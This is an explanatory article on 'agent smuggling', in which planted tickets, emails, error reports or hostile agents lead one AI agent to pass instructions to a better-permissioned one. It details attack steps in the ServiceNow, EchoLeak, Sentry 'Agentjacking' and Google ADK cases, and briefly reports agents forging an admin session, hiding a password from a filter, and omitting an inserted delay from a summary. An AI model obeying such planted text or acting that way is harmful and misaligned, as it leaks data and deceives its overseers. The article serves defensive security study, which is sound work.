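# AI agent smuggling: how attackers use one AI agent to exploit another inside organisations

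## What agent smuggling means and how company agents are connected

AI agent smuggling is an attack in which someone gets one of an organisation's AI agents to pass instructions to another, which acts on them with its own or its user's permissions. For example, a help desk might use one agent to read and sort incoming tickets. An attacker files a ticket that tells any AI agent reading it to copy data from another customer's ticket and email it to the sender. The sorting agent cannot send email, so it passes the task to a more powerful agent, which emails the data to the attacker.

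Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a firm that sells risk detection for business software, got agents on the ServiceNow platform to do roughly this in a test in late 2025. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, ServiceNow replied that the system was operating "as designed". That answer is partly fair, because the product is meant to let agents hand work to better-equipped agents, and the attack needs little else.

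### Agents, tools and the links between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call to read a record, send an email or run code. Its context window holds everything the model is working from at a given moment, including the user's request, the company's standing instructions, tickets, web pages, descriptions of the available tools and replies from other agents. *The Model Context Problem* repeats the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of the model to a processor and the context window to its working memory.

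All of this reaches the model as text, with no reliable marking to separate instructions from other content. In their survey *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the resulting failure, in which the model misreads untrusted content as an instruction. Nearly all agent smuggling depends on this failure.

Companies often split a job among several narrow agents, with an orchestrator that divides the work and assigns the parts. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, built a small investment assistant of this kind to attack. Its orchestrator took customers' questions, a news agent searched and read the web, and a stock agent could query the portfolio database, trade shares and run Python code. Customers could talk directly only to the orchestrator. But no strict rules governed delegation,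 and the orchestrator typically forwarded a request to whichever agent the request named, so customers could send instructions to the other agents through it. The team built the same assistant in two open-source frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and concluded that most of the weaknesses came from the assistant's design rather than from either framework.

Two open protocols now carry much of this traffic. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data sources, and gave it to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, as *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* recounts. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. The Hacker News' *Critical MCP and A2A Flaws* (2025) explains that MCP connects a model with data, while A2A connects one agent to another. In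 practice the two uses can overlap, because a tool that an agent reaches through MCP may have a second agent behind it.

Under A2A, an agent (the host) can hand a task to a remote agent that runs as a separate service, possibly at another organisation. The host chooses a remote agent by reading agent cards, which are the descriptions A2A agents publish of their identity, skills and address. Whoever operates an agent writes its card. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes one consequence: if the host pastes cards straight into the model's context, the model can mistake a line of the description for an instruction.

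An agent can win work it should not get even when its card contains no hidden instruction. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model 106 requests to book flights and a set of agent cards, including a near-copy of the ticketing agent's card with a different address. When the copy's description repeated the same text three times, the models chose it in 89.6% of cases on average. Between two descriptions of similar length, they chose the more positive one about 98% of the time. Padding the agent's name had the opposite effect, and the models chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time. The tests used old models and only one kind of task, so the percentages should not be applied to a current deployment. They do show that small changes in how an agent describes itself can affect which agent a model chooses.

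A trust boundary is the line around components that one administrator controls and that trust each other by default. Agents that one company builds and runs in a single framework sit inside one such boundary, while A2A is designed to let agents work across several. Unit 42's attack needs a hostile agent in the conversation, and Unit 42 considers it less of a risk where everything stays inside one boundary. That judgement is reasonable for hostile agents but less reassuring for the help-desk case, where every agent belonged to the same system and the outsider only submitted a ticket, which the first agent was supposed to read.

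### Confused deputies

Security engineers had a name for the underlying problem long before language models existed. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the system's billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file gave the compiler that file's name as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

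AI agents are deputies that take orders in prose, which makes them easier to confuse. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a recent case. Manifold Security, which sells protection for running agents, placed a comment in the description of a proposed code change. The comment was invisible on the reviewer's screen and plainly legible to the reviewer's AI agent. The agent, working with the reviewer's credentials, then started a process in a different project, read a confidential wiki page and posted the page where the author of the change could see it. Every one of those calls was within the agent's permissions. (Manifold ran the test with the agent cleared to use its tools without asking, which removed the point at which a person might have noticed.)

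That case involves only one agent, so it is an example of a confused deputy but not of agent smuggling. In agent smuggling, a second agent receives the request from another of the company's agents. By then, the outside text has already passed or bypassed any checks the company has put on it.

### Where the attacker stands

Agent smuggling has no agreed definition, so the one in the opening sentence is a working definition. It requires two agents, one of which receives an instruction from the attacker and acts on it with authority the attacker does not have. An attacker can do this from three positions.

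- The attacker controls only text that an agent reads, such as a ticket, an email, a web page or a log. All the agents are honest. One of them mistakes the planted instruction for part of its task and gets another agent to carry it out, a pattern known as second-order prompt injection.
- The attacker controls an agent that a company's agent talks to, say an outside research service that a finance agent consults. The hostile agent is itself the carrier. It can read each reply and adjust the next message, which a planted ticket cannot do. In Unit 42's demonstrations, a hostile agent of this kind extracted a financial assistant's configuration and got it to buy shares.
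- The attacker runs an agent that seeks out other people's agents and tries to take them over. Here the victim never chose to make contact. Public agent cards, which exist so that agents can find one another, would serve such an attacker as a directory.

To plant text, an attacker needs only a channel that the company already leaves open to strangers, and most companies have several. An attacker using a hostile agent must first connect it to one of the company's agents. Unit 42 considers that a low bar because the attacker need only convince a victim agent to connect to a malicious peer. This assessment fits an open network where agents pick partners from their cards, but it fits much less well when a company approves each outside agent by hand.

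The definition excludes two related subjects. One is the use of AI to hack ordinary software, where a model finds or exploits a bug in a server but no second agent takes instructions. The other is agents that misbehave without an attacker. TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'* describes tests by the security laboratory Irregular, which gave agents routine work in a simulated company. When refused a document, one multi-agent research system found a secret key in the application's code, used it to forge an administrator's session and fetched the document anyway. Two agents drafting social media posts hid a password in the text to get it past a data-loss filter. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* mentions a more everyday case, in which an assistant booked its user into gym classes weeks further ahead than the rules allowed.

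The damage in such cases can look much like the result of smuggling, and the two agents with the hidden password were certainly cooperating. But no outsider had sent an instruction, so defences that look for one would have found nothing.

### The name and its rivals

The best documented of several uses of "smuggling" in this subject is "agent session smuggling". Unit 42 published the term on 31 October 2025, according to the date on the Japanese edition of its post, *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025). In this attack, a hostile agent adds covert instructions to an ongoing session with a victim agent, between the victim's request and the expected answer. Unit 42 had not seen the attack used outside its own tests, and its post advertises Palo Alto Networks products as protection. The first use of the broader term "agent smuggling" for the whole family of attacks is unknown.

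Within months, people were using the term loosely. Pillar Security's *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation*, an entry in a vendor's catalogue of AI risks, classifies it under agents acting with someone else's identity and attributes the problem to gaps in A2A and similar protocols. Unit 42 says that it found no vulnerability in A2A itself and that the technique would affect any protocol that keeps track of earlier turns of a conversation. The disagreement matters in practice because Pillar's remedies are mostly identity checks, such as authenticating every handoff and rejecting mismatched claims. The hostile agent in Unit 42's scenario would pass these checks without impersonating anyone, because it is the research assistant that the victim meant to call. Unit 42 also recommends signed agent cards, but concedes that they do nothing about a trusted agent that an attacker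 has subverted.

Aviatrix, another vendor, adds to the confusion by dating the discovery to early 2024, more than a year before Google announced A2A, and by describing agent smuggling as session hijacking through weak authentication. Session hijacking is a different, older attack in which the attacker steals the identifier of someone's session and uses it to impersonate them. MCP had this problem because its earlier versions set up long-lived sessions with identifiers that could be stolen. According to Akamai's *La nueva especificación de MCP*, written before the release, the version due on 28 July 2026 was expected to remove the problem by dropping such sessions from the protocol. An agent that smuggles instructions into a session doesn't steal an identifier, because it is already a legitimate party to the conversation, and the harm comes from the instructions it adds.

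The name also recalls HTTP request smuggling, which researchers at the security firm Watchfire described in 2005. In that attack, two web servers process requests in turn but disagree about where one request ends and the next begins. An attacker can therefore hide a second request inside the first, and the rear server treats it as separate. The attack stops working once both servers read message lengths the same way. Agent smuggling has no equivalent fix because the receiving model acts on what a message means, so a smuggled instruction still works even when both agents agree on where every message starts and ends.

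Other writers describe parts of the same territory without the word, or use the word for something narrower:

- NHIMG's *Instruction Smuggling* uses its title phrase for directives hidden in content that a model should treat as data, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection and needs only one agent.
- LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle*, written when A2A was brand new, is about a hostile agent that abuses its agent card to win all the tasks.
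- Cohen, in *One Agent to Rule Them All*, describes one malicious agent compromising an entire A2A system, including theft of data and spread to other agents.

"Protocol pivoting" has had the most press coverage of the rival terms. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, defines it as a multi-step attack that enters through one agent protocol and exploits trust between protocols to reach capabilities available only through another. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who coined the term, then reported a series of flaws in MCP servers belonging to Google, JPMorgan Chase and others. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the servers fetched addresses supplied by an agent without checking where they led, so whoever steered the agent could reach internal systems. Web developers know this flaw as server-side request forgery.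 Some coverage in October 2026 was less specific and presented the flaws as malicious instructions passing from agent to agent. A server that fetches an address is not an agent, so these cases meet the definition of agent smuggling only where one agent persuaded another to make the request. Much of the story rests on Mohiuddin's own account, although Google's advisory credits him and rates its flaw 8.0, or high. Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers the whole class a variety of prompt injection, as *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports. He has a point about how the attacks enter, but the label doesn't identify which component then trusted which, and an engineer would need that information to repair the system.

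### Places in the OWASP and MITRE lists

Neither of the two standard catalogues has a single entry for agent smuggling. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, announced its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. Agent smuggling relates to at least six of the ten entries. The table matches the parts of an attack to the entries that fit them best, based on the short descriptions in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and, for cascading failures, in *OWASP Top 10 Agentic*.

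| Part of the attack | OWASP entry |
|---|---|
| Planted text changes what the first agent is working towards | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
| An agent uses a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose | ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| An agent acts with inherited credentials or access that the attacker lacks | ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| The planted instruction stays in memory and affects later work | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning |
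| One agent's message carries the instruction to another | ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| One bad decision sets off others along the chain | ASI08, Cascading Failures |

OWASP (2025) uses ASI01 for hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. Pillar Security maps session smuggling to ASI03 and ASI07, which fits its view of the attack as impersonation. ASI10, Rogue Agents, is a separate entry for agents that go wrong without an attacker.

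Summaries of ASI07 differ on how well it covers the hand-over between agents. TechRepublic's summary covers unauthenticated or unprotected messages, which excludes the help-desk case because the first agent was genuine and nobody tampered with its message. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes the case by adding a lack of "semantic validation", meaning a check on whether a message's content makes sense for the task. A company that addressed ASI07 with encryption and certificates alone would secure the connection between its agents but remain vulnerable to smuggling.

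MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists each technique separately, so a case of agent smuggling appears as a sequence of entries. Planted text is the indirect form of its LLM Prompt Injection technique. Two techniques added in autumn 2025, AI Agent Context Poisoning and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, describe what may happen after an agent reads the text. Academic taxonomies also split the attack. Xu and colleagues class indirect prompt injection as an exogenous threat, which runs one way from an outsider to the agent, and the spread of malicious information between agents as an interaction threat. They consider research on interaction risks among agents still largely exploratory and well behind work on making a single model's prompts safe.

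## How planted text takes control of a first agent

In the help-desk attack, the sorting agent has to treat a customer's ticket as an instruction before a second agent is involved. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that hostile prompts came from the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application feeds retrieved material to a model, anyone who can write that material can give the model instructions without access to the application. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on their own test applications.

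### From a ticket to a tool call

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The context window starts with the developer's standing instructions and the tool descriptions. The agent adds the user's request and sends everything to the model, which usually replies with a tool call. The agent runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model determines that the task is complete.

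Indirect prompt injection leaves this loop as it is and supplies one of the tool results:

1. The attacker writes instructions in a place that an agent will read, such as a ticket.
2. A user gives the agent an ordinary task. A tool fetches the ticket, and its text enters the context window.
3. The model treats the ticket's instructions as part of the task.
4. The model calls a tool to carry them out, and the agent runs it with whatever permissions it holds.

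The attacker acts only in the first step and may wait days for the second. The agent's tools determine how much harm the fourth step can do.

The third step closely resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program pastes them into its own query. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input separately so that the database never runs it as a command. The blog post *Agentjacking* (2026) explains that language models have no such separate channel. Everything in the context window reaches them as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

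Developers label tool results by putting tags around them, and AI companies train models to give the tagged text less authority. But a tag is more text in the same sequence, and training gives the model only a tendency to respect it, which is weaker than a rule that software enforces.

Choi and colleagues measured how loosely models read such markings. They gave GPT-5.2 structured records, in which quotation marks separate one field from the next, and hid a counterfeit record inside a text field. Ordinary software would have ignored the counterfeit, because its quotation marks carried an extra character that means "treat this as plain text". GPT-5.2 returned the attacker's value in 41.8% of cases. When the researchers replaced the quotation marks with dollar signs, which no parser would accept, the rate was still 38.8%.

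### Who can write to what an agent reads

Some of the places an agent reads are open to anyone, while others admit only people the company has chosen to deal with.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Public forms, tickets and error reports | Anyone, often without an account | Someone sets an agent to work through them |
| Email | Anyone who knows an address | The assistant reads the inbox or retrieves the message to answer a question |
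| Web pages, including comments and reviews | The site's owner and anyone the site allows to post | The agent visits the page or finds it in a search |
| Shared documents and code | Colleagues, outside collaborators and the maintainers of imported software | The agent opens the file or runs the software |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever operates the tool's server | The company connects the tool |

The attacker can often hide the text from people. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing's sidebar assistant followed instructions on a web page even though the person viewing the page could not see them. They also noted that attackers could use search-engine optimisation to move a planted page up the search results.

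Entry points that fewer people can use tend to carry more authority. A tool description is in the context window before the user asks for anything, and checking it once may not keep a company safe. *Agentjacking* recounts a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a server first offered a harmless tool and later changed the tool's description. The new description led the agent to forward the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker.

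Coding agents also read instruction files that describe how to work on a project, and treat them as trusted guidance. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious software library wrote its own instruction file. OpenAI's Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and didn't mention the delay in its summary of the changes. OpenAI replied that the attack added little to the risk already posed by a malicious library. That is mostly right, since such a library can already run code, but the file also let the attacker influence what the agent told the developer.

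### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract internal data from it by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's report.

Microsoft used a classifier to catch planted instructions in incoming material. The researchers evaded it by phrasing the instructions in their email as an ordinary business request to the human recipient. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. Copilot then followed the planted instructions and put the most sensitive details it could find into a web address in its answer.

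Copilot could not send email, so the researchers needed another way to get the data out, and three features of Microsoft's software provided one:

- Copilot's output filter removed ordinary links but missed a less common way of writing them.
- Outlook and Teams load images automatically. When the address belonged to an image, the employee's own program requested it and so transmitted the data inside the address.
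- A security policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but a Teams preview service on the approved list would fetch any address it received.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen, at most, something like a broken image.

Reports call EchoLeak "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The attack still requires the victim to use Copilot and Copilot to retrieve the message. An earlier Copilot flaw, which *Trust No AI* (2024) describes, also began with an email and collected data from the inbox, but it needed the victim to click a link. Researchers found that flaw in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July. Reddy and Gujral's claim that such attacks were largely considered theoretical before EchoLeak is therefore too strong, although EchoLeak did remove the need for a click.

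Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it knew of no customers attacked through it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The research agent visited the attacker's web address from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace on its own machines.

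### Agentjacking

An attacker needs even less to reach an agent that reads error reports. Sentry collects crash reports from software, including code running in website visitors' browsers. To collect reports from those browsers, the site has to publish a key that lets anyone submit reports but not read them. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), published on 9 June, shows how an attacker can use that key to run code on a developer's computer. Tenet has a commercial interest in the finding. *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported the company's launch eight days later.

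Tenet submitted fake errors to Sentry containing a section that imitated Sentry's advice on fixing a problem. The advice was to download and run a package, which Tenet had written for the test. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open Sentry issues, the agent fetched the report through MCP, treated the advice as genuine and ran the package with the developer's permissions. The package checked for credentials and reported back to Tenet's server. A real attacker's package could have stolen the credentials. The agents still ran the code when Tenet told them to ignore untrusted data.

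Three numbers from this work have circulated widely, and they measure different things.

Sentry keys published by 2,388 organisations would accept a fake report. Sentry intends these keys to be public, so the figure is the number of organisations where an attacker could plant text. It does not show how many of them have an agent that reads the reports.

Planted text had an 85% success rate in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* repeats the figure but doesn't give the number of attempts or indicate whether Tenet reworded the text between them.

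The figure of "more than 100" is the least clear of the three. Tenet's post reports that more than 100 agents acted on fake errors in controlled testing, and says agents ran the code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* refers to over 100 "real-world targets". Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the package, in a test period that ended on 17 June. The count may have grown after Tenet's first post, but 100 agents could also belong to far fewer than 100 organisations.

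Hackread does not report whether the organisations had agreed to take part. If they had not, the result is better evidence about real deployments, but Tenet obtained it by running its code on their machines without permission.

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one string from Tenet's test, which an attacker could avoid by changing the wording. The blog post *Agentjacking* noted in mid-June that Sentry's reply was known only through Tenet. Sentry's position has some merit, because a service that accepts reports from any visitor's browser cannot easily tell a real crash from an invented one. Tenet concludes that the attack can now be stopped only at the agent itself, but it sells agent security and so has a commercial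 interest in that conclusion. It has since publicised a related technique called Ghostjacking, described in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026).

### Agent data injection

An attacker can also take control of an agent's actions by giving it false facts. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. Suppose an agent reads email as a series of records, each with a sender and a body. The mail service fills in the sender, and whoever wrote the email controls the body. The attacker writes a body that includes what looks like the start of another record, with a colleague's name as the sender. The model then reads the single message as two and attributes the second to the colleague.

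The paper's notation shows how this differs from a planted instruction. An agent gives the model its instructions *I*, trusted data *T* (such as the sender's name) and untrusted data *U* (such as the message body). The attacker can add text *A* only to *U*. The symbol ≈ means the model produces almost the same output in both cases.

- Planted instruction: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)
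- Agent data injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

A planted instruction makes the model behave as if its developer or user had written the attacker's text. In data injection, the model keeps working on the user's task but relies on the attacker's version of the facts.

Choi and colleagues got this to work on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one test, a developer asked the agent to apply a fix that a maintainer of the project had recommended. The attacker's comment contained a fake second comment that appeared to come from a maintainer and suggested a command. The agents normally refused such suggestions from strangers but accepted this one because of the forged name. By default they asked the developer for approval before running the command, but the on-screen explanation cited the maintainer's advice, so the developer had little reason to object.

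In another test, the attacker proposed a malicious code change. Its description included a fake record of the agent fetching the code and receiving a harmless change. The agent mistook the harmless change for the real one, reviewed it, judged it safe and moved to merge the malicious code, which it had never read.

A filter that looks for commands has little to detect in these attacks, because they use names, roles and tool results, which genuine records also contain. In the researchers' tests, Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that looks for planted instructions, flagged 326 of 935 ordinary injection attempts (about 35%) and none of the 108 data injections. A different checker, which compared the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 because the actions matched the request.

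### How often models obey

In the same experiments, Choi and colleagues tested the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates work with email, Slack, banking and travel bookings. With no added defences, the agent carried out about two of the benchmark's 935 planted instructions (0.2%). However, 49.1% of the data injections succeeded. The researchers attribute the 0.2% rate to training that teaches models to distinguish instructions from data.

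The 0.2% rate applies to fixed attacks. The planted instructions came with the benchmark, and the researchers do not report rewording the ones that failed. An attacker who can keep trying has better odds. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is about 18% for 100 attempts and 86% for 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because a text that the model has learned to ignore will probably fail every time. But an attacker who learns from failures could do much better than this calculation suggests.

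The tests that produced the 0.2% and Tenet's 85% differ in more than their models, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A typical planted instruction is meant to divert the agent from the user's request to the attacker's. In Tenet's test, the developer had asked for a fix and the planted text offered one, so following it looked like part of the task.

Other cases fit this explanation. *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* (Jacobs) describes a software maintainer who hid a blunt command in his library's output, telling AI agents to delete code. A developer who found the command reported that Claude had noticed and ignored it. By contrast, the AI Now Institute planted a note in a project that agents were reviewing for security. The note recommended a "security check". According to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026), it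 worked unchanged on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The test shows that models newer than GPT-5.2 can still fail, but it does not show how often.

A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is weak reassurance for a company estimating its own risk, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until it works. Anyone can install Claude Code or Codex, so an attacker can test each version on a private copy and plant only the one that succeeds in a ticket, even though they may never see how the company's agent responds.

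## How a deceived agent uses another agent's permissions

A deceived agent can do only what its own tools allow, unless it gets another agent to help. In the help-desk example, the sorting agent could not send email, but a better-equipped agent treated its request as ordinary work.

### One hop

The simplest relay takes place between two honest agents:

1. The first agent reads a ticket, web page or log that contains a planted instruction and mistakes the instruction for part of its task.
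2. It finds that it has no tool for the job.
3. It writes a request to a second agent, or the orchestrator finds one that can help. The request may repeat the attacker's text or put it in the first agent's own words.
4. The second agent has the right tool and treats the request as coming from a colleague. It does the work with its own permissions, or with those of the user who started the job.

In the third step, the attacker's text gains authority because the second agent receives it as its task. The first agent received it as a tool result, which should carry less authority than a user's request.

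The change is easier to see in the previous section's notation (instructions *I*, trusted data *T*, untrusted data *U* and the attacker's text *A*). Here, *R* is the request that the first agent writes.

- First agent: LLM₁(*I*₁, *T*₁, *U*₁ + *A*) → *R*
- Second agent: LLM₂(*I*₂ + *R*, *T*₂, *U*₂)

The attacker's text reaches the first agent through *U*, where it should have no authority, and the first agent mistakes it for an instruction. The text then reaches the second agent as part of *I*, where instructions belong. The second agent has not confused data with an instruction, because the first agent is entitled to instruct it. Training a model to tell instructions from data should therefore help the first agent much more than the second.

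The request also loses information as it passes between agents. The second agent sees a colleague's name instead of the original author's and can't tell that the text came from outside the company. Plain text preserves neither fact, so the system would have to record them separately, for instance in a label showing that a customer's ticket prompted the request. The attacker's wording may disappear too, so an odd-looking ticket addressed to "any AI agent reading this" can reach the second agent as a colleague's routine request to copy one field into another.

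### The ServiceNow test

ServiceNow's software runs help desks and other internal services, and Now Assist is its AI product. Costello's test for AppOmni, which the firm published in November 2025, used two ready-made ServiceNow agents. One categorises incident tickets by reading and summarising them. The other can read, create and update records across a wide range of tables. Costello put both in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. He also created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

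The attack ran in this order:

1. The low-privileged user filed a ticket. Its description claimed that an agent could finish its work only after copying the contents of another, confidential ticket into this one. It added that the agent could look for other agents if it was unable to do so itself.
2. The administrator asked the categorising agent to deal with the new ticket.
3. The categorising agent read the description and accepted the extra job.
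4. It recruited the record-management agent.
5. The record-management agent read the confidential ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket.
6. The low-privileged user opened their own ticket and read them.

In this version, the stolen text arrives in a record the attacker already has permission to open, so they don't need email. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out and got one to give a malicious user the administrator role.

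Nobody had placed the two agents in a common workflow. Now Assist lets agents find each other when one cannot complete a request alone, a feature called agent discovery. One component manages the flow of information and delegates tasks. Another, which ServiceNow calls the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable agent. Three defaults made the record-management agent available to that search:

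- The language model supported discovery. Both models that customers could choose at the time did so.
- The agents were on the same team. Now Assist automatically groups agents that a company deploys to the same channel.
- The agents were discoverable. Now Assist marks them this way when a company publishes them.

AppOmni found that most users and even platform administrators do not know the components behind discovery exist.

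Unless a company configures them otherwise, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, so an agent helping a junior employee gets only that employee's access. But the user who starts the work may not be the person who wrote the text the agent reads. Costello's low-privileged user only needed someone with more access to ask an agent about the ticket. AppOmni considers any agent especially exposed if it reads a field that someone other than its user filled in, and most help desk work involves reading such fields.

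Because both agents were working for the administrator, this rule also means that the second agent did not bring higher access rights to the attack. The record-management agent provided a tool that could write to the attacker's ticket, and the administrator's privileges gave access to the confidential ticket.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests. AppOmni doesn't explain why it failed, but the planted text presented the theft as a step towards categorising the ticket. As with Tenet's fake error reports, following the text would have looked like part of the agent's job.

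The attack also requires that the agents' tools can run without a person approving each action. A system setting can make all of an agent's tools run this way if any one of them does, but ServiceNow leaves it off by default. The three defaults therefore explain how the agents found each other, but not why the copying needed no approval. AppOmni recommends supervised execution for powerful tools and separate teams for agents with different duties.

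ServiceNow's security staff confirmed to Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello likewise told The Hacker News that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI". He and ServiceNow differ mainly over how much responsibility customers should carry. ServiceNow is asking them to secure a feature that many apparently don't know they have.

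The same post advertises AppOmni's product for monitoring these agents. One researcher ran the test on a system he set up himself. The result shows that the relay can work but gives no basis for estimating how often it would.

### When the second agent has greater access

The second agent can also have access rights that nobody else in the chain has. РБК-Україна's *Експерти б'ють на сполох* describes a case that Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security found in the public code repository for Google's ADK, a toolkit for building agents. The repository used one bot that dealt with the public and another with much greater access. The second bot ran when a trusted account posted a comment containing a particular tag.

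An attacker could use planted text to make the public bot write that tag. The system treated the public bot's account as a collaborator on the project, so the tag counted as a developer's request. The privileged bot then ran inside the software's build and test system, where it could read access tokens and alter comments.

Unlike Now Assist, this system checked who was asking. It confirmed that a genuine account had posted the tag, but it had no way to check who had caused the bot to post it.

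Google fixed the flaw but refused to pay a bounty, arguing that an attacker would still need some social engineering and a human maintainer's final approval. Those requirements are a good reason to rate the risk of malicious code lower, but they offer less protection for the access tokens if the privileged bot could read them before a maintainer reviewed anything. Costello's test had already used one agent to recruit another, although РБК-Україна presents this technique as the world's first "agent against agent" attack.

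One agent can also pass an attacker's instruction to another without sending a message. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security describes attacks on coding agents in their makers' own repositories. With OpenAI's Codex, several stages of a job can share a workspace, and a later stage treats what an earlier one wrote there as trusted context. If different agents run the stages, a file can carry the attacker's instruction from one agent to the next, just as a request can.

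### Do models trust other agents more than people?

These cases show that a relay is possible, but not whether the second model is easier to persuade because the request comes from an agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025). They built small agents, some of which could run commands on a computer, and tried to make the agents install malware that would give an attacker remote control. All the tests ran on the researchers' own virtual machines.

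The researchers tested three ways of getting the malicious command to an agent. In the direct test, they put it in the prompt. In the document test, they hid it in a file that the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question. The peer test used the same kind of file, but the agent that read it passed the command to a second agent, which had the tool to run it. The second agent's standing instructions were to work "efficiently and securely" as a technical assistant that other agents call on for specific operations.

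The current version of the paper covers 18 models, and all of them ran the malware at least once in the peer test. In an earlier version, which covered 17 models, 82.4% ran it. The three that resisted were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and all three ran it in the later tests.

| How the command arrived | Earlier version: models that ran it | Current version: models that ran it at least once | Current version: share of all model and prompt combinations |
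|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 74% |
| Planted document | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 58% |
| Request from another agent | 82.4% | 100% | about 81% |

The rates changed mainly because the researchers tested more prompts. The earlier version used a single form of the command. In the current version, they combined three forms of the command with two persuasive messages, making six prompts per test, and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked. They also dropped one model and added two.

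The last column is a count from the paper's detailed results, which list the outcome for each of the 108 combinations of model and prompt. It is the best guide to how vulnerable the models were, because it distinguishes one success in six from six in six.

On either measure, the difference between a direct prompt and a request from a peer agent is about 6 or 7 percentage points in the current version, down from about 41 in the earlier one. The claim that models obey other agents when they would refuse a person therefore depends largely on the weaker of the two sets of tests.

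Results varied widely between models, however, and a peer's request made the most difference to those that were otherwise hard to persuade. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the malware for one of six direct prompts, one of six planted documents and four of six peer requests. Llama 4 refused every direct prompt and document but ran the malware for four peer requests. GPT-4o-mini ran it every time in all three tests, so a peer could not make it more compliant. GPT-4o ran it for four direct prompts and four peer requests. Llama 3.3 was slightly more resistant to a peer, running the malware five times rather than six.

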